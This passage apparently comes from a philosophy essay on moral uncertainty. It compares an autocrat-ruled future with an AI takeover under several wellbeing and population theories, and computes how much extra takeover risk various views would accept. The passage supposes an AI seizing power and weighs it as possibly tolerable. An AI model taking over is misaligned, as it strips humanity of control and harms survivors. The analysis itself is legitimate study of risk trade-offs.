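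The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several ways to decide. One is to follow the theory she finds most plausible, which would mean choosing the autocrat. This ignores how much is at stake on each theory, so it could lead her to accept a 49 percent chance of committing an atrocity to avoid a 51 percent chance of doing something slightly wrong.

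She could instead multiply what is at stake on each theory by her confidence in it, a method that philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. In billions of lives, the comparison is

$$0.9 \times 3.2 \approx 3 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.1 \times 4{,}000 = 400,$$

so the takeover wins easily. It would win even if her confidence in the total view were only 0.1 percent. This isn't a quirk of the example. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the total view's choice, even for someone who thinks the total view is probably false.

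The calculation assumes that one life counts equally on both theories. This assumption is fairly natural here, because both value the wellbeing of people now alive and disagree only about adding others. It is much harder to say how many lives are worth one person's freedom from domination. Theories that only rank options don't supply amounts to multiply. One suggestion is to count each such theory's ranking as a vote, but a vote again ignores the stakes.

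Another solution is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. With only two futures to choose from, each theory's gap becomes 1, and the autocrat's future wins by 0.9 to 0.1. But Lockhart's rule rescales the theories afresh for each decision, so a theory on which the options barely differ in value gets as much influence as one on which they differ greatly. It can also lead to a series of choices that is worse than some alternative according to every theory. Other philosophers would equalise how widely each theory's values vary across all possible options. This avoids rescaling for every decision but requires deciding how much weight to give each possible option.

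Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't help, because a 10 percent confidence in the total view isn't very small. Another option is to cap how much value any outcome can have. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that near the cap, saving a person counts for less because others are already safe, which is hard to justify to that person.

None of these methods is clearly right. The best reason not to let the total view settle this question is that its ranking depends on the least reliable numbers in the comparison. Nobody has good evidence about whether an autocrat or an AI would realise more of the attainable value. If she thinks the two orderings are equally likely, the enormous stakes cancel out and the effects on people alive today settle the question. But if she thinks one ordering is even slightly more likely, the stakes no longer cancel out.

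### The rankings in one table

The table assumes a mild ruler and an even chance of surviving the takeover. Except in the last two rows, it also assumes that survivors are about as free and comfortable as the ruler's subjects.

| Theory | Ranking | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Autocrat better | Survivors feel more than twice as good as his subjects |
| Desire theory, actual desires | Autocrat better | People want freedom about as much as everything else combined, and the AI grants it |
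| Desire theory, informed desires | Autocrat better | People would want freedom that much if they understood both futures, and the AI grants it |
| Objective list theory | Autocrat better | Autonomy multiplies the value of other goods, and the AI leaves survivors free |
| Capabilities | Autocrat better, without any sum | No reversal without weights, but the ranking lapses if survivors gain a capability that his subjects lack |
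| Freedom from domination | Autocrat better if domination is one cost among others | A life under a master is worse than death, or only human masters count |
| Any of the first four theories, for a persecuted minority | Takeover better if the AI doesn't persecute them | Fewer than about a quarter of people survive |
| Total view, with a vast future | Autocrat better at 5 percent against 1 percent | The AI would realise the larger share |

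### Better than a takeover, but how good?

A future can be better than a takeover and still be dreadful. By the earlier inequality for racing, cutting the risk of an autocrat-controlled future by 20 percentage points justifies extra takeover risk of at most

$$20 \times \frac{\text{good} - \text{autocrat}}{\text{good} - \text{takeover}}$$

percentage points.

Suppose a hedonist sets $f$ at 0.05 and an objective list theorist sets it at 0.45. Both give people an even chance of surviving a takeover and expect survivors to be as badly off as the autocrat's subjects, so both consider the autocrat's future twice as good as a takeover. But the hedonist values the two futures at 0.95 and 0.475 and should accept only about 2 extra points of takeover risk. The objective list theorist values them at 0.55 and 0.275 and should accept about 12. Someone who gave each theory equal weight, and measured both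 on the same scale, would accept 8.

On the total view, a good future can be so much better than the autocrat's that the difference between the autocrat's future and an AI takeover hardly matters. If a good future would realise all the attainable value, the autocrat's future 5 percent and a takeover 1 percent, the limit is $20 \times 95/99$, or about 19 points. A longtermist could therefore think the autocrat's future five times as good as a takeover and still accept nearly one extra point of takeover risk for every point of autocracy risk removed. But a free future may fall far short of the best one. If it would realise only 10 percent of the attainable value, the limit drops to about 11 points.

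A member of the persecuted minority, whose wellbeing is 0.2 under the autocrat and 0.4 under the takeover, should accept an increase in takeover risk of up to about 27 percentage points to prevent this autocracy. A member of the majority should accept less than 7. If a government raised the risk by 15 points to prevent the autocracy, the minority would therefore be better off in expectation and everyone else would be worse off.
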